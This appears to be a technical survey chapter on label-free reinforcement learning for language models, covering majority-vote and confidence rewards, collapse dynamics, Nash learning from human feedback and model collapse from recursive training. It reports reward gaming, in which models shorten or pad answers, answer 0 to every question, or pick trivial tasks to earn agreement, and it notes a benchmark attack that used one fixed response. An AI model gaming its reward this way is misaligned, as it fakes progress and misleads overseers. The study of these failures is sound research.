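Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.3 and another wrong answer with probability 0.2. Under the agreement reward, each answer's reward equals its probability. An update that multiplies each probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescales gives about 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17. After five such updates, the probabilities are about 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03. The average reward rises from 0.38 to 0.83, while accuracy falls from 30% to 6%. If the leading answer were right, the same updates would raise accuracy from 50% to 91%.

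The majority-vote reward has a sharper effect, because in a large group the leading answer gets a reward of nearly 1 and the others get nearly 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes an early proof that such a reward drives the most likely answer's probability to 1, whether or not the answer is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the policy converges to the initial majority answer if the majority never changes and every update raises that answer's probability. Keeping the same majority requires a fairly large group, because in groups of three the right answer in the example would win the vote more than a quarter of the time.

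On this account, training can make single answers at most as accurate as the initial majority vote. A model that is right on 55% of single attempts, but whose majority answer is right on 70% of questions, would end up at 70%. He et al. tested the account by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. The model's top answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its existing answer, whether it was right or wrong.

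### Paying for confidence

Self-confidence rewards skip the vote and pay the model for assigning high probabilities to its own text. He and colleagues compared four of them with majority voting and found that the failures depended on the formula:

- One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. At 0.99 per token, 100 tokens score 0.37 and 200 tokens score 0.13, so the model learned to write very short answers.
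- Two rewards are based on entropy and average over the tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model padded its answers with repetition.
- Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. It degraded gradually, as majority voting did.

He et al. trained a model on about 17,000 maths problems, rewarding it for answers that matched its own majority vote. On three competition benchmarks, it at first matched or beat a model trained on true labels, but then its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

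Agreement among a model's samples can also rise when the model learns the right answers, so rising agreement alone isn't enough to diagnose the problem. But in *From the Inside Out* (2026), the share of samples that matched the most common answer rose much faster when the reward came from voting than when it came from true labels.

### How much exploration prevents collapse?

A term that spreads probability over more answers can prevent collapse if it is strong enough. In November 2026 Hwang and Hwang calculated the strength needed for a single question with $n$ possible answers. In the simplest version of their model, the score of answer $i$ changes at the rate

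$$p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac1n - p_i\Big).$$

The first part is the fixed-reward gradient of the agreement reward, and the second pulls the policy towards the uniform policy with strength $c$. Suppose one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally. Setting the leader's rate to zero gives either the uniform policy or

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M).$$

As $M$ rises from $1/n$ to 1, the right-hand side starts at $1/n$, peaks at $n/(4(n-1))$ when $M$ is one half, and falls to zero. The starting value and the peak are the thresholds, which are 0.1 and 0.278 for ten answers.

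| Strength $c$, ten answers | Stable policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Only policies with one dominant answer | At $c = 0.05$, the leader ends with 95% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.278 | Both kinds | At $c = 0.2$, a leader that starts below 24% falls to 10%, and one that starts above 24% grows to 76% |
| Above 0.278 | Only the uniform policy | Every answer ends with 10% |

Prevention is therefore easiest early in training. Once one answer has half the probability, only a strength above the upper threshold will dislodge it. The thresholds also depend on the reward. With ten answers and groups of 16, the lower and upper thresholds are 0.0875 and 0.243 for the agreement reward but 0.363 and 0.766 for the majority-vote reward, so a strength that works for the agreement reward can be much too weak for the majority-vote reward.

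Preventing collapse in this model doesn't improve the answers. The uniform policy, for example, guesses at random. Hwang and Hwang also prove that any exploration term that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it can keep a right answer among the samples but can't make it more likely than a wrong majority answer. Raising the sampling temperature does even less, because it changes how fast collapse happens, not whether it does.

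### A bonus before or after the division

A trainer might add a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient times the negative logarithm of the answer's share of the group. If seven samples in a group of eight agree, those seven get a reward of 1 for matching the majority and the eighth gets 0. The eighth sample's bonus is larger by the coefficient times $\ln 8 - \ln(8/7) = \ln 7 \approx 1.95$, so its total reward is higher if the coefficient exceeds $1/\ln 7 \approx 0.514$.

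GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the trainer adds the bonus before dividing, the division scales the vote and the bonus equally, so the threshold stays at 0.514. If the trainer adds the bonus after dividing the votes, the threshold rises. The standard deviation of seven 1s and one 0 is 0.33, so the division widens the gap between majority and dissenter from 1 to about 3, and the coefficient has to exceed 1.55. For a policy that still spreads its probability over many answers, the threshold is slightly lower, about 1.38. For groups of 64 near collapse, the threshold is 0.24 if the bonus is added before the division and 1.95 if it is added after.

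Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions on 128 competition-style maths problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps with groups of eight. Without a bonus, one answer took at least 95% of the samples on 66% to 79% of the problems, excluding those that were nearly decided at the start. Adding the bonus before the division with a coefficient of 0.6 cut this to 2% or less in all six runs, while adding it after the division with the same coefficient left it at 62% to 77%. By varying the coefficient, they found that the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, as predicted.

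The effect on accuracy was mixed:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.354 | Not given | 0.603 |
| Voting | 0.481 | 0.561 | 0.526 |
| Voting with the bonus | 0.365 | 0.710 | 0.569 |

The bonus kept right answers available on many more problems, but it removed nearly all of the gain at pass@1. Plain voting is better for a user who wants one answer, but a user who can draw 32 answers and has a model to choose among them is better off not training at all, at least on these problems.

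### The model that always answered 0

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Performance improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question. The analysis above treats questions separately, so it predicts instead that a collapsed model gives each question that question's own majority answer.

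One question was how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose in its working, but then gave 0 as its final answer. Another was to find the maximum speed of a wheel under friction, and the model again wrote the right formula but answered 0. Every sample agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward of 1.

No single question had 0 as an obvious favourite, so something must have carried the answer from question to question. Ding (2026) explains in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* how shared parameters can cause this. In Ding's model of $N$ yes-or-no questions, the log-odds of "yes" on each question is a number specific to that question plus $\lambda$ times a number shared by all the questions. In a language model, the shared part could be a general tendency to write 0.

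With groups of three samples, voting pushes a question towards its leading answer with average force $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the leading answer's probability. Suppose half the questions lean to "yes" at 62% and half to "no" at 62%. The two halves push the number they share in opposite directions with a force of 0.057 each, so the pushes cancel. If sampling noise then tilts that number slightly, so that the first half lean to "yes" at 65% and the second half to "no" at 59%, the forces become 0.068 and 0.044, and the next updates increase the tilt. This continues until the leading answers reach about 79%, where the force peaks and further tilts start to shrink.

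The outcome depends on whether the individual questions settle before the shared number grows too large. Each question-specific number gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, so questions take longer to settle as $N$ grows. The shared number gets the signal from all of them and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$, so adding questions gives it more time to grow before they settle. In Ding's simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and questions that started at 62%, the critical size was about 536 questions. Below that size, each question settled on its own initial majority answer, while above it, all the questions usually converged to the same answer and accuracy fell to chance even as the reward went to 1. This fits the finding that Ding set out to explain, in which He and colleagues saw stable training on up to 128 problems and collapse on 512 or more.

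Ding also tested the cause of collapse in a small Transformer that decides whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version subtracts the network's output for the swapped halves from its output for the original input, which cancels anything that pushes every input towards the same answer. This version never collapsed until Ding added a shared bias back, and with a strong bias almost every run failed. This is good causal evidence, but only for a toy task with two answers. Predicting the outcome from the untrained network was harder. The best method correctly predicted whether collapse was more likely than not in 71% of cases, and one network that was safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

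### Why wrong votes can still help

Shared parameters can also help the trainer. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (October 2026) measured how much the direction of the update changes when majority votes replace true labels. They scored the same responses both ways and calculated the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

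True-label updates from different questions differ from each other, so Wilson and colleagues used that difference as the baseline. For Qwen3-4B-Base, true-label updates from two halves of a batch had a cosine of 0.606, compared with 0.600 for a majority-vote update from one half and a true-label update from the other. After correcting for the limited number of questions, they estimated the cosine between majority-vote and true-label updates at 0.999, with a 95% interval from 0.965 to 1.043. The intervals for all five models they tested included 1.

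Wrong labels do little damage here because a question's own gradient has very little effect on the model's answer to it. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, that gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on the question. In the first batch of 256, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the voting update still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them, to a first approximation.

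The effect of reward errors on training depends on whether they point the same way. If a trainer flips each true reward at random with probability $\varepsilon$, a right answer earns $1-\varepsilon$ on average and a wrong one earns $\varepsilon$, so the right answer stays ahead by $1-2\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon < 1/2$. At a flip rate of 30%, the expected update keeps its direction but has 40% of its original size. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this, then flipped the same fraction of rewards by a rule, choosing the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. At 20%, the cosine between the resulting update and the true one dropped to 0.29. At 30% it was −0.13, so training would have moved slightly away from the right answers. The errors from majority voting were about as unrelated to one another as those from a random reward.

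The comparison covers only the 164 of 256 questions in the main batch that gave mixed results under the true labels. It leaves out questions where all 16 responses are wrong, because the true-label update is then zero and has no direction to compare with. This omission matters because voting can still push the model towards a popular mistake on those questions.

Wilson and colleagues also trained the model for 20 steps with each type of reward, majority votes and true labels, and tested it on MATH-500. Average accuracy on a single answer rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. Training on votes therefore achieved most of the single-answer gain from true labels, but only about a quarter of the majority-answer gain.

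That quarter is still more than the one-question theory allows. Among the 134 hardest test problems, the model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66. Training with majority-vote rewards on other problems corrected 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling alone would change, while 4.4% of the majority answers that were initially right became wrong. He and colleagues saw similar transfer in a tiny experiment. They trained the model on each of six problems separately, rewarding mostly wrong answers, and each time it learned to solve two other problems. They had picked those two from problems on which the model's most confident samples were usually right, so the result shows that transfer can happen, but not how often.

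### Which outcome to expect

The two accounts agree more than they seem to. A preference for answering 0 is an error shared by every question, like the flips by response length. A larger batch averages out errors specific to single questions but does not reduce shared errors. In Ding's model, batch size has almost no effect on the critical number of questions.

Training length also matters, because the runs by Wilson and colleagues lasted 20 steps and the collapses described above took hundreds. Over the nine steps they tracked, errors from voting accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. After step 15, the model's entropy rose sharply for reasons they did not investigate. Their results support short training on fresh and varied questions, with labels from the current model. Labels from the frozen original model were nearly as accurate but produced much less of the true update.

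Results also depend on the starting model. According to Ding's theory, models that start out confident benefit more, but confidence helps only if it correlates with correctness. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tried, only those with extra mathematical pretraining improved when rewarded for matching the majority answer. Self-certainty rewards failed in every setting they tested.

Small datasets are safer because the model can settle on a majority answer for each question before it develops a preference shared across questions, so the damage from a wrong majority is limited to that question. But training then mostly increases the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

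### Testing the repairs

Some repairs add variety to the samples. EVOL-RL, which Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, pays majority answers between 0.5 and 1 and minority answers between −1 and −0.5. Within each band, solutions with more unusual reasoning earn more. The method also adds an entropy bonus and allows larger increases for rare, high-scoring responses. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME problems without labels and tested it on the 2025 problems:

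| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 15.9% | 37.4% |
| EVOL-RL without the entropy bonus | 6.6% | 27.8% |

Unlike the rare-answer bonus, EVOL-RL improved both measures. In this test, the entropy bonus contributed far more than the novelty reward. That makes sense because the reward bands never let a dissenting answer score higher than a majority answer, so the novelty reward alone can vary the reasoning but can't stop the model from settling on one answer. The novelty reward mattered more when the model was trained on MATH-500, where removing it cut pass@16 on the 2024 AIME from 43.2% to 27.0%.

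Another fix targets the final answer. The sucrose solution contained the right number until its last few tokens, where training can most easily increase agreement. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) blocks the gradient on the answer tokens, so that the vote can change only the reasoning and formatting. It also refines the vote by having the model compare pairs of its own solutions. In ten-epoch runs, plain voting fell to near-zero accuracy, while training with the answer gradient blocked stayed close to training with true labels. Giving answer tokens a quarter of the normal gradient was still stable, but half led to gradual decline and three quarters to rapid collapse.

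On nine benchmarks, the masked method averaged 35.2%, 31.2% and 43.3% for three small models. Training on true labels gave 35.6%, 31.5% and 43.9%, and the best checkpoints from plain voting gave 32.6%, 30.9% and 41.4%. Masking therefore mainly improves stability, since plain voting came close when training was stopped at the right point. Finding that point required a validation set with true answers. Drawing more votes did not help. Without the pairwise comparisons, masked training averaged 34.7% with 16 samples per question and 34.4% with 64, which took more than three times as much compute.

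Voting across rephrased versions of a question is meant to filter out answers that depend on the wording. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the votes stayed stable with this method but declined with plain voting. But Ye and colleagues found that the method beat plain voting on only one of their three models and became unstable in long runs.

Ding tried rewarding variety across questions to stop a model from giving them all the same answer. In the small Transformer this kept "yes" and "no" balanced, but accuracy fell to chance. The network had learned a different pattern, unrelated to the task, on which its samples could agree.

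Preparing the model before majority-vote training can also help. Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned a small Llama model on 43,500 worked solutions to maths problems. Majority-vote training then improved it, especially when they had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. However, they kept only solutions with correct final answers, so this method still needs labels, but at an earlier stage.

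Agreement is even easier to exploit when the model also chooses the questions. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had models propose tasks and repeatedly judge whether they could do them, and rewarded consistent judgments. The models drifted towards trivially easy or needlessly complex tasks, because these produced reliable agreement. Kale and Dhami added filters for repetition, telltale keywords such as "video", and unnatural wording. With the filters, a Llama model's score on an outside test of recognising unanswerable questions rose from 56.1 to 63.1.

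Another approach replaces the vote with practice questions whose answers the model sets itself. In *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026), a model that can both read and draw images uses a test question to write similar questions with fixed answers, then generates pictures to match. Fine-tuning on these examples improved scores on 17 image-and-text benchmarks by an average of 6.39% relative to the original model, compared with 0.59% for TTRL. The same model checks whether each picture supports its answer, so a picture it misreads can still introduce a wrong label.

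## What happens when a model is rewarded for beating its own answers?

Majority voting rewards an answer for matching the model's other answers. With a judge that compares two answers at a time, the reward can instead be the chance that an answer beats a fresh sample from the same model. The model's average win rate against itself is always one half, so it can't show whether training is working. Researchers instead ask whether any rival policy would beat the model.

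### Preferences that no score can represent

The judge's verdicts form a preference matrix, whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the judge, or a randomly chosen person, prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$. A conventional reward model replaces this matrix with one score per answer. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, $P_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Scores rank the answers, so if answer 1 usually beats 2 and 2 usually beats 3, then 1 must usually beat 3.

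A group of people can break this rule even if each person is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people and three answers. The first person ranks the answers, from best to worst, 3, 1, 2; the second ranks them 2, 3, 1; and the third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two of the three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Such a loop is called a Condorcet cycle.

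Liu, Long and colleagues prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that scores can reproduce the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, if at least three people rank the answers at random under a fairly general model. However, people's rankings are far from random when a question has one clearly correct answer.

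When no set of scores can represent the preferences, the fitted scores depend on which answers the trainer sampled. Munos and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons between a policy's samples gives each answer the right win rate against that policy, but not against other policies. In the three-person example, if the policy gives answer 1 half the time and the other two a quarter each, the fitted scores put answer 3 first because it beats the most common answer. Once answer 3 becomes common, a refitted model puts answer 2 first. So if the trainer refits the reward model on fresh samples, the rewards depend on the policy, even though they stay fixed between refits.

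### A policy that no rival beats

Munos and colleagues propose training a preference model that reads both answers and estimates $P_{ij}$ directly. Write $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that a sample from $\pi$ beats a sample from $\pi'$. Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

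This is a two-player game in which each player picks a policy. The game is symmetric, so the best worst-case win rate is one half. The solution wins at least half the time against every rival, and two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium. In the three-answer cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each answer with probability one third, and each answer wins against this policy exactly half the time.

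In the regularised version, each player also pays a KL penalty with coefficient $\tau$ for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_0$. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau},$$

which is the earlier target behind a KL penalty with a win rate in place of the fixed reward. The policy appears on both sides, so the formula doesn't give the answer directly.

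### Going round the cycle

With win rates as rewards, the exponential update from earlier sections multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta w}$ before rescaling, where $w$ is the answer's win rate against the current policy. As an example, we can use the cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability 2/3, with $\beta = 6$ and a starting policy that gives answer 1 a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. Answer 3 wins 54.2% of the time against this policy, answer 1 wins 50% and answer 2 wins 45.8%, so answer 3 gains probability first.

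| Round | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Win rate of the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 54.2% |
| 2 | 43% | 16% | 42% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 21% | 18% | 61% | 56.6% |
| 6 | 9% | 40% | 51% | 57.0% |
| 9 | 14% | 76% | 10% | 60.9% |
| 11 | 45% | 52% | 3% | 58.1% |
| 13 | 81% | 15% | 4% | 61.0% |
| Average of rounds 0–12 | 30% | 40% | 31% | 51.5% |

The lead passes from answer 1 to 3, then to 2 and back to 1, and the swings widen, as they did in rock-paper-scissors with finite steps. By round 13 the policy is easier to beat than it was at the start, but the average of the first 13 policies is close to the equilibrium.

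The average does better because probabilities cannot exceed 1. An answer that kept beating the past policies by a fixed margin would have grown exponentially, so no answer can have done so for long. In this example, no answer can beat the average of $T$ policies by more than

$$\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\beta T} + \frac{\beta}{72},$$

where $p$ is the answer's initial probability. The first term shrinks with more rounds, but the second shrinks only with smaller steps. With $\beta = 0.6$ and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about one percentage point.

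To deploy the average policy, a company would have to keep every past model and pick one at random for each request, so *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) treats convergence of the final policy as a practical requirement. The problem persists when players update on sampled outcomes. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that their day-to-day behaviour then concentrates near single actions, even in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is an even mixture.

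### Bringing the last policy back

One remedy is to pull the policy towards the reference at every round. The trainer raises the current policy to the power $\alpha$, multiplies it by the reference raised to the power $1-\alpha$, and applies the same update. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an even reference, the policy in the example goes from 50/25/25 to 41/22/37, 32/26/42, 28/33/39, 28/37/34 and 32/37/31. It still cycles, but spirals inwards. After these five rounds, the best rival beats it 51.0% of the time.

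The pull toward the reference makes the updates settle at the regularised equilibrium with $\tau = (1-\alpha)/\beta$, here 1/12. This matches the original equilibrium only because the reference is uniform. A different reference can leave the final policy easy to beat. For example, with a reference of 80/10/10, the regularised equilibrium is about 58/8/34, and answer 3 beats that policy 58% of the time.

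Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, uses the mixture of the current and reference policies as the opponent as well as the starting point. They prove that each round with step size $\eta$ removes at least a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium, apart from an error of at most $2\eta^2$. If the steps shrink suitably, the divergence after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. For $\tau = 0.1$, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds. The bound doesn't depend on the probability of the reference policy's least likely answer, which matters for language models because most possible texts have a tiny probability.

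Munos and colleagues tried a neural version on text summarisation, with a large language model as the judge. They compared four kinds of opponent: the current model (self-play), the initial model, mixtures of the two, and a model whose parameters are a moving average of past ones. Training against the initial model produced a policy that beat the initial model 94.3% of the time but beat the self-play policy only 21.1% of the time. A mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the initial model did best, beating the self-play policy 59.2% of the time. The self-play policy beat the initial model 98.3% of the time, more often than the policy trained specifically to beat it. This suggests that some of the differences came from imperfect optimisation, and they did not tune each method separately.

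**Proximal steps** add a second anchor, the policy from the previous round, and penalize the learner for moving away from it. Each round, the trainer finds an approximate equilibrium of the game with both penalties, then uses the resulting policy as the second anchor for the next round. Because this anchor keeps moving, its penalty doesn't bias the final policy. The same is true in the neural version of mirror descent.

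A proximal step uses win rates against the new policy itself, where the ordinary, circling update uses win rates against its predecessor. In the three-answer cycle without a reference penalty, a policy close to the even split moves away from it under the ordinary update, its distance multiplied by about 1.15 each round. Under the proximal step the policy moves back toward the even split, because the multiplier is about 0.87.

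*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) proves that the last policy converges under this scheme for some classes of parameterised policy. Its guarantee for plain self-play requires a strong enough reference penalty, but its guarantee for the proximal version does not. The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of the model's past parameters as the second anchor, which avoids solving a separate game at each step.

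In a test that trained Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, and used a larger model as the judge, Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons with plain self-play and 53.4% with Online DPO, a method that assumes Bradley–Terry scores. The test excluded Nash-MD because sampling from its mixture was too slow, so the results don't show whether Nash Prox or Nash-MD works better on language models.

Another option is to use optimistic updates, which counter the rotation without a reference policy by adding a correction based on the previous step. *Unregularized Linear Convergence* proves that the last policy converges quickly if some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability. That condition fails when some possible answers are plainly bad, as gibberish usually is.

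### Repeated preference optimisation

Many trainers skip the preference model and fit the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then sample new answers, collect new comparisons and repeat. Chen and colleagues analyse such a loop for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). With unlimited data, each round of IPO gives exactly

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_0^{1-\alpha}\, e^{\beta P\mu_t},$$

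where $\mu_t$ is the distribution that supplies the answers for comparison. A share $\lambda$ of $\mu_t$ comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. At $\alpha = 0$ the reference never changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ each round uses the last policy as its reference.

**Cycles.** Consider a cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, and both the fixed source and the reference are even. Chen and colleagues prove that the even split is unstable when

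$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the condition holds for every positive $\beta$ and $\lambda$, so smaller steps slow the oscillation but don't stop it. For any preference matrix, they also prove convergence from every starting point when

$$\alpha + \frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\lVert P - \tfrac12 \rVert < 1,$$

where the norm is the most that the matrix of margins can stretch a vector. In the earlier cycle with $\alpha = 0.5$, convergence is certain for $\beta\lambda$ below about 3.5, and oscillation sets in above 9. The example with $\beta = 6$ converged although the theorem doesn't cover it, so the proved range is cautious.

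**Loss of entropy** occurs when the preferences do have a ranking. Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 in 60% of comparisons. The gap between their win rates is then 0.1 whatever the policy, so each round adds $0.1\beta$ to the log-odds of answer 1. With $\beta = 2$ and an even reference, the policy settles at 55% for answer 1 when $\alpha = 0$, 88% when $\alpha = 0.9$ and 98% when $\alpha = 0.95$. At $\alpha = 1$ the log-odds grow without limit, so the probability of answer 1 approaches 1. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for any number of answers if preferences grow stronger with distance in the ranking.

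They also name sampling from the current policy as a cause of concentration, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the two-answer example, $\lambda$ has no effect. Their lower bound on the top answer's share depends on $\lambda$ through $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which rises until $\lambda$ reaches one half and then falls.

The experiments used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each pair among four answers to a prompt, Chen and colleagues picked one of these attributes at random and converted the difference in scores to a preference probability, which gave a matrix for each set of four answers. Of 7,497 matrices, 118 contained a cycle and 4,924 had the strong kind of ranking that the collapse theorem assumes. The team then ran the formula for 3,000 rounds on each of these matrices.

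Oscillation in the cyclic cases and loss of entropy in the ranked cases both grew with $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In separate runs that varied $\lambda$, more sampling from the current policy slightly raised the final entropy on average. Parallel runs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a related method, gave similar results, except that $\alpha$ had little effect on oscillation. These runs used no language model, and the cycles came from the random choice of attributes. Under 2% of the sets had a cycle, so loss of entropy looks like the more common risk when few answers compete, though the theorem of Liu and colleagues concerns much larger sets of answers.

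Real training runs may be too short to show either effect. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, which rewards win rates against the current policy and makes that policy the next reference. This is the case $\alpha = 1$. In theory, only the average of the method's policies converges, but they ran three rounds and kept a single model. Some of their data came from earlier rounds. A version without it scored 6 to 10 points lower, though each result comes from one run.

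Errors can also accumulate over rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that if noisy comparisons distort one policy, using that policy as the reference for the next round carries the distortion into that round's objective.

### What an undefeated policy is worth

An equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against any rival, but it can leave out answers that nearly half of people prefer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, show that if one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium policy gives only that answer, even if each majority is 51%. This makes the policy robust to many errors in the preference model, because the result holds even if its estimates of the majorities' sizes are wrong, as long as it identifies which answer in each pair most people prefer.

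When no answer beats all the others, the policy has to mix answers. Munos and colleagues describe a population in which 30% of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 35% prefer 1 to 3, and 35% prefer 3 to 2, with each group indifferent about the other pairs. The equilibrium gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, while a reward model fitted to evenly sampled comparisons picks answer 1 every time. The mixing comes from this cycle of preferences and does not guarantee any group a share, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to preserve minority preferences. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth transformation of the win rates can, in general, make the equilibrium match a chosen distribution of preferences.

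Average satisfaction can suffer too. Suppose users rate the usefulness of answers from 0 to 1 and prefer A to B with probability $\sigma(5(u_A - u_B))$. 70% of users rate A 0.2 and B 0, while the other 30% rate A 0 and B 1. A wins 51.4% of comparisons, so at equilibrium the model always gives A, with an average rating of 0.14. Always giving B would average 0.30.

Part of this loss is unavoidable for any method that learns only from such comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the worst-case ratio between the best possible average value and the value a method achieves. With the factor of 5 used here, no method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee a ratio below about 2.5. Nash learning matches this limit, even when the policy has to stay near a reference. For large factors, the worst-case ratio of standard reward-model training is at least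 about twice as high, and with the reference constraint it can grow exponentially with the factor or be unbounded. These results are the best argument for the equilibrium as a goal, though they assume unlimited data and an exact solution.

None of these guarantees covers whether the answers are true. If judges prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant correct answer, the equilibrium will favor the mistake too. Tsai and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. But GPT-4o also supplied the example answers, rated the training samples and judged the final test, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's particular preferences. They also cite an attack on the same benchmark, where a program got an 86.5% win rate by giving the same specially written response to every question.

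## What happens when a model's outputs become its next training data?

A model's outputs can end up in its successor's training data without a judge comparing those outputs. People post generated text and images on the web, and developers collect training data there. Some developers also train on generated data deliberately because real data is scarce or private.

This loop has a simple distribution map. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of real data, $P_t$ the model's output distribution in round $t$, and $\lambda$ the share of generated samples in the next training set. The map is

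$$D(P_t) = (1-\lambda)P^* + \lambda P_t.$$

With unlimited data, a flexible enough model reproduces its training distribution, so $P_{t+1} = D(P_t)$ and

$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*).$$

At $\lambda = 0.9$, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error. At $\lambda = 1$, the model never changes, so every output distribution is a stable point. Training only on generated data therefore does no damage in this idealised case, where the model copies its data perfectly. Imperfect copying causes damage, and at $\lambda = 1$ nothing corrects the model after an error.

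### One rare item

Suppose 1% of real texts mention a certain rare disease, and the first model matches that rate. Each later model mentions the disease at the rate found in 100 samples from the model before it. The chance that none of the first model's 100 samples mentions the disease is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the second model will never mention the disease, and neither will any later model trained this way.

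Averaged over many such loops, the disease's share stays at 1%, but each loop ends with a single item holding all the probability. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that an item's chance of being the survivor equals its original share, so the disease takes over in 1% of loops and disappears in the rest. The chance that two samples from the model differ falls by an average of 1% per round, so it halves in about 69 rounds. With a million samples per round, halving would take about 690,000 rounds.

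New real data can bring back an item the model has lost. If 10 of the 100 samples in each round are new real texts, the disease has about a 10% chance of returning per round. Reusing the same 10 real texts protects only the items they contain.

A language model generalises from its training data instead of counting the texts in it, so it can give some probability to a text that the data lacks. But generalising can also introduce errors that sampling alone would not.

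### The reports of collapse

Shumailov and colleagues use the term model collapse for a decline over generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output. Rare items disappear from the output first. Later, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. The model then generated a 64-token continuation for every 64-token block, and these continuations became the next training set. Fine-tuning on the real text had cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. Later models trained only on generated text lost 20 to 28 points of that gain. When each round also included a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor.

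The model generated its continuations with beam search, which looks for highly probable text instead of sampling at random. The experiment therefore combined accidental loss of information with a bias toward probable text.

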